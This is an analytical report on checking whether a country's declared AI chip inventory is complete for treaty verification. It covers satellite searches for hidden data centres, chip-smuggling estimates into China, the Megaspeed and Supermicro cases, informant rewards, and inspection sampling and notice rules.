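A program that recognises every data centre can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, ten of which are hidden data centres. If the program finds all ten but also flags 1% of the other buildings, it would produce about 1,010 suspects, 99% of them false alarms. The list would still be useful for planning visits, but a building's presence on it would be very weak evidence of a violation.

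Scher and Thiergart, who prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, are more doubtful. They expect that a state that already has the chips could hide clusters of 5,000 H100s. Each cluster would need about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 H100s in total. If training one model across all of them cost 30% more than at a single site, a government set on breaking a treaty could easily afford it. The government might also use unusual power sources, such as naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

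Both papers come from MIRI, and they disagree less than they seem to. The draft treaty's claim is about sites above 10,000 H100e, while Scher and Thiergart worry about clusters half that size. The draft rates satellites as only somewhat useful at 1,000 H100e and does not rely on them at 100 or below. The papers also consider different kinds of owners. Companies built most of today's large sites in the open because they had no reason to hide them, but a government preparing to evade a treaty could choose buildings that are harder to identify from satellite images.

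The main clue, visible cooling fans, is already missing at some large sites that no one is trying to hide. Epoch AI says that Amazon's standard data-centre building has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less viable as chips use more power in the same space.

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the largest would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues likewise expect difficulty detecting data centres that have strong security and are underwater or otherwise hidden.

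In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found that an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100e would need 150–200 MW, which existing submarine cables could deliver, and that the sea would cool it. Satellites would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water.

Repairs would be the main difficulty for an underwater site. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and many common repairs to such clusters require someone to handle the hardware. Construction would also be hard to hide, because only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground or disguised industrial sites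 more likely. Seismic sensors might pick up vibration from an underground site's cooling machinery, but only from close by, so inspectors could use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

Satellite images that showed no undeclared sites would add little support to the example claim at the start, which tolerated 5,000 missing H100e, because a single site of that size would be below the 10 MW at which Clymer's program succeeded. The images would better support a claim that no undeclared site has 100,000 H100e or more. As chips improve, a site of the same power can also hold more computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100e today could hold about 26,000 in two years.

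Government agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring foreign computing capacity. The institute argues that technical checks on declared data centres are worth little unless each side is confident that the other has no large undeclared ones. It adds that governments may want an agreement before the technology for those checks is ready, and would then have to rely on intelligence. The methods it lists are intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and accounting for chips through the supply chain.

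Such monitoring would not depend on the other country's cooperation, and an agency could combine a faint heat signal with an intercepted message that outside researchers would never see. But a government that relied on secret methods could not easily show other countries how likely those methods were to find a hidden site. If it reported finding none, that might satisfy its own leaders, but a treaty body would have to take the report on trust.

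## Informants, criminal cases and black-market reports

An owner can hide a cluster from registries and satellites, but not from the people who buy, transport, install and pay for the chips. Any of these people could tell a verifier about chips missing from official records.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a case that journalists at The Information uncovered. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a data centre there to fool any Nvidia inspectors. Some weeks later the chips left for China.

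An auditor who compared the invoice with the shipping documents might have found nothing wrong, because the chips did go to Malaysia first. The journalists based their account on procurement documents and interviews with smugglers, Nvidia employees and distributors.

### Whether anyone would talk

A lack of reports about hidden sites is evidence that an inventory is complete only to the extent that somebody would have reported such a site. Suppose 50 people know about a hidden cluster, and each has a 2% chance of telling a verifier within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells a verifier is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is only 5%. A government that frightens one of them will probably frighten them all, so the true chance could be lower.

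Grunewald and Fist warn that people who collect evidence inside China risk retribution from the state. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly also limit what BIS, the US export-control agency, can investigate there. BIS has six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Grunewald and Fist conclude that a lack of detailed cases does not prove smuggling is rare.

Informants can be mistaken or dishonest. A rival firm may invent a hidden warehouse, and a dismissed employee may exaggerate. A list of serial numbers is much more useful than a rumour because a verifier can check the numbers against the registry and the manufacturer's sales records.

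### Rewards for informants

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, would reward people who report export violations. If their information led to a fine, they could receive 10% to 30% of what the government collected. In 2023, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling to Huawei. An informant in a case like that could receive $30 million to $90 million.

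Informants would have to provide information from their own knowledge or analysis that the Commerce Department did not already have from another source. Foreigners would qualify. Informants could report anonymously, although the department might require their names before paying. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. Compliance staff and internal auditors could claim a reward only in certain circumstances, for instance if they had raised the matter inside the company at least 120 days earlier. An employer who dismissed an informant in retaliation would have to reinstate them with double back pay.

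Under the text the Senate passed, the department would also have to update informants at least every 90 days. A statement from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, gives the interval as 30 days.

The bill is modelled on a reward programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Grunewald and Fist report that the programme has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people and received tips from at least 130 countries. They also recommend letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty.

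The bill's main weakness for a completeness test is that it rewards only reports of export violations. An engineer who revealed that her company had legally bought 5,000 chips and left them out of a registry would receive nothing. Someone who exposed a foreign smuggler might also receive nothing, because the reward is a share of the money collected and the smuggler might never pay. A treaty body that wanted informants would need its own fund to pay them.

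The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026. The House was then holding it "at the desk", meaning it had not sent the bill to a committee, according to wtfvote.us' record of the bill's progress, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved its own version on 22 April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. No later House action is known, and the bill is not among the three that Eastland names as cleared for the annual defence bill. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

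### Payments and trackers

Investigators can trace payments as well as chips. Grunewald and Fist say a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while uncovering its illegal activities can take years. A verifier would still have to estimate how many chips the payments bought.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of AI chip smuggling into China, uses an American indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch AI assumes that half the chips were B200s and converts this sum into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. If the servers had contained only H100s at $25,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for two other cases, the total would have been 100,000 H100e.

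In August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden trackers in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. According to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which summarises that report, the authorities usually put the trackers in the packaging but sometimes inside the servers. The shipments included Dell and Supermicro servers and Nvidia and AMD chips. Reuters relied on anonymous sources. Dell said it was unaware of any such programme, and Nvidia said it did not install secret trackers in its products.

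A tracker can reveal where a shipment went after the last stop in its paperwork, but smugglers have learned to search for trackers and remove them. If they left one in a Malaysian warehouse, the servers would appear to still be there. The authorities also can't tell from the results how common smuggling is, because they chose suspicious shipments to track. If 30 of 100 tracked shipments went to China, the rate among all shipments could be far below 30%. To estimate that rate, the authorities would have to track a random sample of shipments as well.

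### Allegations, pleas and convictions

An indictment is an accusation that prosecutors have yet to prove. In a plea agreement, the defendant admits to certain facts, which may be only part of what happened. A conviction at trial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but only of the offences charged. Waiting for convictions would protect a verifier from false alarms, but it would leave out most of the chips that investigators have good reason to think are missing.

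Most of the public evidence still consists of allegations. Epoch AI lists twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 282,000 H100e. It excludes attempts known to have failed. The table groups these cases, and its rows add up to slightly less than the total because of rounding.

| Cases | Chips | H100e | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro indictment | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
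| Reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore | 50,000 | 111,000 | 40% |
| Five other cases of diversion | 19,400 | 19,100 | 7% |
| Five deals with evidence of both diversion and resale | 9,300 | 9,200 | 3% |

The two largest cases make up about 90% of the total, and nobody has proved either in court. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. Epoch AI cites a plea agreement for just one case, in which 1,776 H100s, or 0.6% of the total, are believed to have reached China.

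Nvidia denies that smugglers are taking its chips into China, according to Lawfare's introduction to an interview with a journalist who says he has traced the whole smuggling chain. Grunewald and Fist quote Nvidia as saying that it insists its customers and partners "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions", and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit".

Nvidia may not know what resellers do with its chips. Grunewald and Fist add that American law gives exporters a reason not to look too closely, since they face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. Nvidia could therefore sincerely deny that its chips are being smuggled and still be wrong. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for new investigations of chip sales to China. Those investigations might produce records that journalists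 have not seen.

### Reports from sellers in China

Selling smuggled chips is not illegal in China, according to Epoch AI, so sellers can advertise. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell banned chips, and spoke to 11 of them. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

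Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House of Representatives committee cites The Information's interviews with members of eight smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 per chip, the price in the Malaysian case, these deals would amount to at least 16,000 H100s.

Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on one of the sites gave their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying these averages to every listing gives:

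57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

Grunewald and Fist consider the data patchy and probably unreliable, and use them mainly as evidence that a market exists. Some listings may be fake, and several brokers may be offering the same chips, but the largest deals probably never appear on a public website.

### Epoch AI's estimate from diversion

Epoch AI combined these kinds of evidence to estimate how much computing capacity smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. It made one estimate from chips leaving legal channels and another from sales inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

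Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from the list of cases. It includes between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips. It then reduces the total to account for false or exaggerated reports, using a median accuracy of 80%, and divides the result by the share of diversion that has become known. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

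A simplified calculation shows how much the result depends on the last step. The midpoints of the ranges for the large cases, plus the other ten cases in full, total about 190,000 H100e. Assuming 80% accuracy leaves about 150,000 H100e of detected smuggling.

| Share of diversion detected | Total smuggled | Never detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 H100e | 1,350,000 H100e |
| 25% | 600,000 H100e | 450,000 H100e |
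| 60% | 250,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |

The evidence is the same in every row, but lowering the assumed detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimated total by eight and moves it across almost all of Epoch AI's interval.

Epoch AI chose a median detection rate of about 25%, partly because of estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals. The comparison is reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for AI chips. The rate also changes over time, because cases can take months or years to become public.

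Epoch AI also gives inconsistent ranges for the detection rate. Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10–80%, but a footnote gives 10–60%, with a median of 24.5%. The footnote's range is more likely to be the one used in the model, because 24.5% is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%, as the median would be in a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed quantities. The median is almost the same in both versions, so the choice of range matters most for the low end of the estimate.

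### Epoch AI's estimate from resale

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI uses 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. It assumes a vendor usually sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

The range for sales per vendor affects the total most. With 75 vendors, the total would be 15,300 chips a year if each sold 204, and 900,000 if each sold 12,000. Epoch AI raises the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the United States banned the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips during those months, and that one seller handled almost $400 million.

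Epoch AI's model also assumes that changes in the market affect every vendor's sales, but that each vendor's sales vary on their own too. If the sales varied only independently, high and low figures would largely cancel, and the total would look more certain than it is. The total would vary too much if all vendors' sales always rose and fell together.

Some buyers arrange their own smuggling and never deal with a vendor. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips go through vendors and brokers, so it divides the total for those sales by 0.82. The result is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

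### How much the agreement is worth

The medians of 530,000 and 700,000 are close, but the evidence behind them overlaps. Five deals appear on both of Epoch AI's lists. The $1 billion of chips the Financial Times found on sale may also include servers from the Supermicro indictment, but Epoch AI says it can't tell how many.

The intervals are also so wide that the two estimates would have been hard to tell apart even if one had been badly wrong. If 150,000 H100e of smuggling has come to light, the resale estimate's median of 700,000 implies a detection rate of 21%, close to Epoch AI's assumption. But the ends of its interval imply rates of 65% and 6.5%, so the resale evidence does little to narrow the range for the detection rate, which is the most important number here.

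Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of about 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In each round of its simulation, it drew one number from each estimate and averaged them, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges that this averaging raises the median and narrows the interval.

Suppose two estimates each give equal chances to totals of 200,000, 600,000 and 1.8 million, so each has a median of 600,000. If all nine pairs of values are equally likely, averaging each pair raises the median to 1 million and reduces the chance of a 1.8 million total from one in three to one in nine, although nobody has learned anything new.

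Averaging the two estimates makes sense if their errors are independent and partly cancel. If the question is which estimate to believe, picking one at random in each round would be safer. With equal weights, and assuming both estimates are roughly lognormal, this would give a 90% interval from about 200,000 to 1.9 million. This interval is a better guide for a verifier because the errors are probably not independent.

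Even a perfect estimate of smuggling would not measure undeclared compute, because an owner in China could declare a smuggled chip or hide one bought legally. An inventory of China that left out every smuggled chip would miss about a third of the country's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

The two main earlier estimates are from CNAS and ChinaTalk. The ranges for smuggled chips are 90% intervals.

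| | Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips (17,500–780,000) | CNAS's figure, taken as 140,000 H100e | 159,000 H100e (64,000–419,000) |
| Smuggled in 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 H100e (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 H100e (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | No estimate | 452,000 H100e (193,500–1.3 million) | 660,000 H100e (290,000–1.6 million) |
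| Source of vendor numbers and sales | News reports and the marketplace search | CNAS, for 2024 | CNAS, with changes for 2025 |

The three estimates share much of their evidence. Grunewald and Fist assumed 17 to 1,000 chips per vendor per month, the source of Epoch AI's range of 204 to 12,000 a year. They based their central estimate of the number of vendors on the Wall Street Journal's figure of 70 distributors, supported by their own search, and allowed for the true number being half or double that. An error in those figures would affect all three estimates.

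ChinaTalk added its own 2025 figure to CNAS's 2024 estimate of 140,000 chips. It counted each of those chips as one H100e, although CNAS's mix included many older A100s. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to only 103,000 H100e, which would reduce ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000. ChinaTalk also calculated the interval for its total by adding the two years' lower bounds together and doing the same with the upper bounds, which makes the interval too wide unless the errors in the two years move together.

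Much of the difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 comes from the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half were newer B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s.

New evidence can change these estimates greatly. In 2023, the same CNAS researchers estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median for that year was eleven times as high. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of the Supermicro case.

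Grunewald and Fist also modelled a second route, in which smugglers set up cloud companies as fronts and buy chips directly from server makers. They gave only a 20% chance that smugglers used this route as well as small resellers in 2024. Yet the two largest cases on Epoch AI's list involve large purchases through a cloud company or another intermediary. A model of many small vendors could badly underestimate smuggling if a few large buyers account for most of it.

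ChinaTalk does have another check. It estimated all the computing capacity China can use, including rented capacity abroad, separately from supply and demand, and both estimates came to about 2.8 million H100e. But smuggled chips make up only 16% of the supply estimate, which has a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. If smuggling were zero or twice ChinaTalk's estimate, the total would still be within that interval.

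## Inspections of data centres

An estimate of smuggling gives a total for a whole country but not the chips' locations. Inspectors can count the chips in a particular building. How much they learn about missing chips depends on where they start counting, which sites they visit and how much warning the owner gets.

### A visit, step by step

At a data centre with 10,000 chips in the registry, an inventory inspection could go as follows:

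1. The inspectors freeze movements. From their arrival, no chip may enter or leave, and someone watches every exit. If the owner has another site nearby, a second team should arrive there at the same moment, or the owner could show both teams the same chips.
2. They obtain the owner's list for the site, with the identifier, model and rack of each chip. The owner has to hand it over before learning which chips they will check, and can't correct it afterwards.
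3. They draw a random sample of chips, using their own random numbers.
4. They read the printed identifiers and have each chip sign a challenge with its private key.
5. They test that the chips work. A short computation can expose an empty case, or an older model under a newer label. Taking one server out of a training run may halt the whole run, so the owner might ask them to wait until it has saved its progress.
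6. They put numbered seals on the servers they have checked. A broken seal at the next visit shows that someone has opened the server.
7. They reconcile the differences. For every listed chip that they can't find, the owner needs to produce a repair slip, proof of scrapping or a new address. For every unlisted chip, the owner has to explain why it has no entry.

### From list to floor, and from floor to list

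Suppose a data centre's inventory lists 10,000 chips, but 100 of them are missing and a side hall holds 500 unlisted chips. If inspectors take a sample of chips from the list and look for each one on the floor, a large enough sample would reveal some of the 100 missing chips. But the inspectors could check all 10,000 entries this way and never come across the 500 unlisted chips.

To find chips missing from the registry, inspectors have to pick chips from the racks and check whether each one is listed. In a data centre with 10,400 chips, 4.8% of them unlisted, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one unlisted chip.

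Inspectors can test whether an inventory is complete only by selecting chips in the data centre and checking that they are on the list, and this test covers only the rooms they can enter. If the owner keeps them out of a hall, a larger sample from the other rooms won't reveal the chips inside it. Inspectors therefore need to sample from every place where chips could be, including storerooms, locked cages and pallets in the loading bay. To find hidden rooms, they could measure the building and trace its power cables, then compare the result with the owner's floor plan.

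### How many chips to check

Sampling works here as it does for sales records. If a share p of the chips in a large population is absent or unlisted, a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of listed chips are absent, inspectors who check 300 have a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of finding at least one absence. If a share p is absent, they need ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) checks to detect an absence with probability c. The table uses this formula with c set to 95%.

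| Share of listed chips absent | Absent chips in an inventory of one million | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are absent and hardly at all on the size of the inventory, so inspectors can sample even a large inventory quickly. At five minutes per chip, a team of four could do 300 checks in a working day. But 1% of a million chips is 10,000, enough for a large cluster. If the tolerance is a fixed number of chips rather than a percentage, inspectors need more checks as the inventory grows.

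The formula also assumes that every check is correct. If inspectors fail to recognise one fake in five, 300 checks have a 91% chance of detecting a shortfall when 1% of the chips are missing.

Checking whole racks to save time would be a worse mistake. Anyone diverting chips may well take complete racks, in which case all the chips in a rack are there or none are. Four racks of 72 chips would then give 288 readings but only four random draws. If 1% of racks are missing, the inspectors' chance of finding a missing one is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 4%.

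### Choosing the sites

Chips may also be at a site that the owner never declared. Suppose analysts have used satellite images, electricity data and company records to list 1,000 candidate sites, five of which hold undeclared chips. If inspectors visit 100 sites at random, they have a 90% chance of missing any given one of the five. The chance of missing all five is about 0.9^5, or 59%, so they have about a 41% chance of visiting at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to visit about 450 sites.

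Inspectors can visit a site and miss the chips hidden there. If they find hidden chips on 70% of their visits to a site that has them, the 41% falls to about 30%.

Outside evidence can raise these odds a great deal. Suppose analysts flag 200 of the 1,000 sites because of unexplained power use or purchases that match no registry entry, and three of the five hidden sites are among them. If inspectors use the same 100 visits on 80 flagged sites and 20 others, chosen at random within each group, they have about an 80% chance of visiting at least one hidden site.

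An owner who worked out what the analysts were looking for could keep all five sites out of the flagged group. The same plan would have only a 12% chance of finding any of them, and a plan that used all 100 visits on flagged sites would have no chance. Inspectors should therefore always keep some visits for sites that nobody suspects.

Inspectors can't select a site that isn't on their list of candidates, however they choose which sites to visit. If a country had five hidden sites and two were missing from a list of 1,000 candidates, inspectors could visit every address on the list and find at most three. If they find no hidden sites, that is evidence about the listed sites, and it applies to the whole country only if other evidence shows that the list is complete.

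### The Megaspeed case

The best-documented attempt to compare inspections with outside records concerns Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore. It was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Most of the evidence comes from Bloomberg's reporting. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 GPUs, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by Thairath Online.

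Nvidia visited 12 data centres that Megaspeed used, owned by eight companies in three countries, and sent its inventory checks to BIS. In mid-November 2025, it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. But Bloomberg's analysis of trade records found that Nvidia's figures omitted 50,000 chips that Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. If those 50,000 are among the 136,000 imported chips, Nvidia had accounted for about 86,000 of the total.

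Inspectors who started from Nvidia's own sales figures could have found every chip listed there and still missed the other 50,000. Bloomberg found the gap by starting from customs records, which Nvidia did not compile.

The missing chips were probably newer ones. According to Crypto News Navigator's retelling of Bloomberg's report, more than half the imports belonged to the Blackwell generation, and most of these had arrived over six months earlier, yet Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells. Half of the 136,000 imported chips is 68,000, and subtracting the 17,544 Blackwells that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 leaves about 50,000.

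When Bloomberg asked about the gap, Nvidia replied in December 2025 that it had checked additional Megaspeed warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found. Storage in a warehouse is one of several innocent explanations that an investigator would have to rule out before concluding that anyone had diverted the chips.

| Innocent explanation | Evidence that would test it |
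|---|---|
| The chips were in warehouses awaiting installation | Serial numbers from a visit to each warehouse |
| Customs data counted some chips twice, on arrival in Malaysia and again in Indonesia | Serial numbers for both shipments |
| One record counted parts or dies, and the other counted whole chips | The part number of each item |
| Megaspeed lawfully sold chips or moved them to another country | Export declarations, and a visit to the new address |
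| The chips were with a repairer | Repair slips, and the repairer's own log |

Storage is a plausible explanation for the gap, since a neocloud may receive chips before a building has enough power for them. But 50,000 idle chips would tie up more than $2 billion at about $45,000 each, the unit value of the November shipment. Without a warehouse count, outsiders can't tell whether storage explains the whole gap or a small part of it.

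Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. This could also have an innocent explanation, since an operator that rents a hall to one company may not know that the machines inside belong to another. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

Nvidia's account of its sales is also hard to reconcile with the shipping records. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Nvidia's statement that it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 and that the US Commerce Department has since allowed it to send only parts and replacements. Yet the November imports alone were worth about $787 million. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* reports that the New York Times put the total at more than $800 million from October 2025 to February 2026, most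 of it in shipments listed as containing Blackwells, and that Nvidia has not explained why the shipments continued.

Megaspeed denies diverting chips. In December 2025 it said that inspections and reviews by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. On 12 November 2026 it added that it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. Megaspeed also says that Singapore closed its investigation into the alleged diversion earlier in 2026 without acting against the company, but CNA reports that Singapore said in October that Megaspeed was still under investigation.

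Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send these companies controlled goods and are likely to be refused one. The department cited a risk that chips could reach unauthorised users, a lower standard than proof that they had done so. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

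Soon afterwards, Bloomberg identified a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre. A Chinese company had offered the rack as collateral for a loan, and the lender's filings included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server manufacturer, had made the rack. Gigabyte then traced the serial numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to CNA's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not name the customer and declined to say whether it had sold to Megaspeed.

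This floor-to-list check was made without entering the building. It also depended on the serial number, and Bloomberg found it harder to trace 32 servers with H200 chips that another company at the same site had disclosed without serial numbers. The Straits Times notes links between the site and Megaspeed, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware there. Even if it had, one rack would account for only 0.14% of the 50,000 chips.

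### The Supermicro charges

Korea JoongAng Daily reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people tied to Supermicro with diverting $510 million worth of servers to China. The servers in Epoch AI's $2.5 billion total allegedly went to a pass-through company first. No verdict is known. If the allegations are true, the buyer in the sales records was not the real user. An inspection of such a buyer is reliable only if inspectors confirm that the devices on site are the ones from the sale.

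### How much notice to give

Inspection rules must also specify where inspectors may go and how much notice the owner gets. Three types of inspection used in arms control differ on both points.

| Type | Where inspectors can go | Notice | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | Declared sites | Weeks | A full count, and new seals | The owner can prepare the site |
| Short-notice | Declared sites chosen at random | Hours to a day | Finding chips that have moved since the last count | Undeclared sites stay out of reach |
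| Challenge | Any site that another party suspects | As little as the parties will accept | Following up evidence of an undeclared site | The host may delay or refuse |

An owner who lends 1,000 chips to someone else for three months of every year can evade periodic inspections on known dates by bringing the chips back in time. One visit on a random date would have a 25% chance of falling in those three months, and two independent random visits would have a 44% chance of at least one doing so. The "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act need not be random, so they could miss such loans.

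Inspectors should also be able to return to a site that has just passed. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that smugglers had installed chips for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in data centres outside China, then dismantled them and shipped them to China after the sites passed inspection. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence about DeepSeek. But the same trick could work against any inspection, because an inspection only shows what was at the site that day. Seals would reveal the removal only if someone came back to check them.

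Short-notice inspections work best against large stocks of chips, which are hard to move quickly. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips can weigh more than 1.5 tonnes, so 5,000 chips in such racks can weigh over 100 tonnes. An owner with a day's warning would struggle to move them without being seen, but might be able to take a few hundred chips out of their servers and remove them in a van.

Challenge inspections matter most for completeness, because they let inspectors follow a lead to an undeclared address. They are also the hardest to agree on, because the accusing government may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and a rival could use them to spy on military bases. A refusal isn't proof of hidden chips, since the host may be protecting something else, but repeated refusals at sites with the same suspicious features would be hard to explain.

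### Who would inspect

BIS already conducts end-use checks, in which officials visit to confirm that exported goods are with the approved buyer. It carried out one at Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement, according to the Hindustan Times article *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

The number of export control officers is the best indication of how many more inspections the US could make. Grunewald and Fist counted six for East, South and Southeast Asia. If each visited one data centre a week for 50 weeks, they would make 300 visits a year. Megaspeed alone used at least 12 data centres, so the officers could visit every site of 25 such customers once, with no time left for the other goods they have to check. They also need the host government's cooperation.

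Inspectors need independence as well as time. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, BIS staff working on Megaspeed had to route requests to Nvidia through the official in charge of export controls or get his approval first. In late 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its own work on the case. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book".

Sellers could do more of the inspecting, since they know the hardware and can make access a condition of sale. Nvidia has reportedly cut its list of authorised customers in the region by more than half, after steps that included data-centre visits, contract checks and user interviews, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a Financial Times report. But a seller that finds a violation may lose a customer. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, and that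 Taiwanese prosecutors charged an Nvidia employee and eight others in August 2026 over an alleged scheme to smuggle 74 servers into China. Seller-run visits can produce useful leads, but a treaty body would want inspectors with no stake in the sale.

### The confidentiality objection

Operators can object that inspectors might learn who their customers are, how their machines are connected and how the building is guarded. Governments have a stronger objection if the chips are used for military work, because an inspector from a rival state could also be a spy.

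One reply to concerns about confidentiality is that an inventory inspection requires only each chip's location, identifier and model, and proof that it works. Inspectors don't need to see any data, software or customer names. The owner can cover screens and clear a customer's work off a server before the test. The owner could also supply the reading devices. If it brought ten identical ones, the inspectors could use one chosen at random and take another away to check for tampering.

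An independent auditor could count the chips and report only the discrepancies, as with an operator's records. Megaspeed's law-firm census would protect its customers in this way, but Megaspeed chose and hired the firm, so a sceptical government would have little reason to accept the result.

If a room is closed to all foreigners, inspectors could measure its power supply to work out the most chips it could run. If 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, a room with a 200-kilowatt supply could run only about 170. It could still store thousands that were switched off, so someone both sides trust would need to look inside for crates. If a country had 20 such rooms and inspectors could rule out storage, they would have to assume that the rooms held up to 3,400 undeclared H100s and count all of them against the tolerance for undeclared chips.

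## Completeness checks in nuclear and chemical disarmament

No international body has yet tested whether a country's inventory of AI chips is complete, but inspectors have made such checks on nuclear material and chemical weapons since the early 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks chemical weapons. In Iraq, North Korea, South Africa and Syria, inspectors compared the government's declaration with outside evidence.

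### Iraq: the limits of checking declared material

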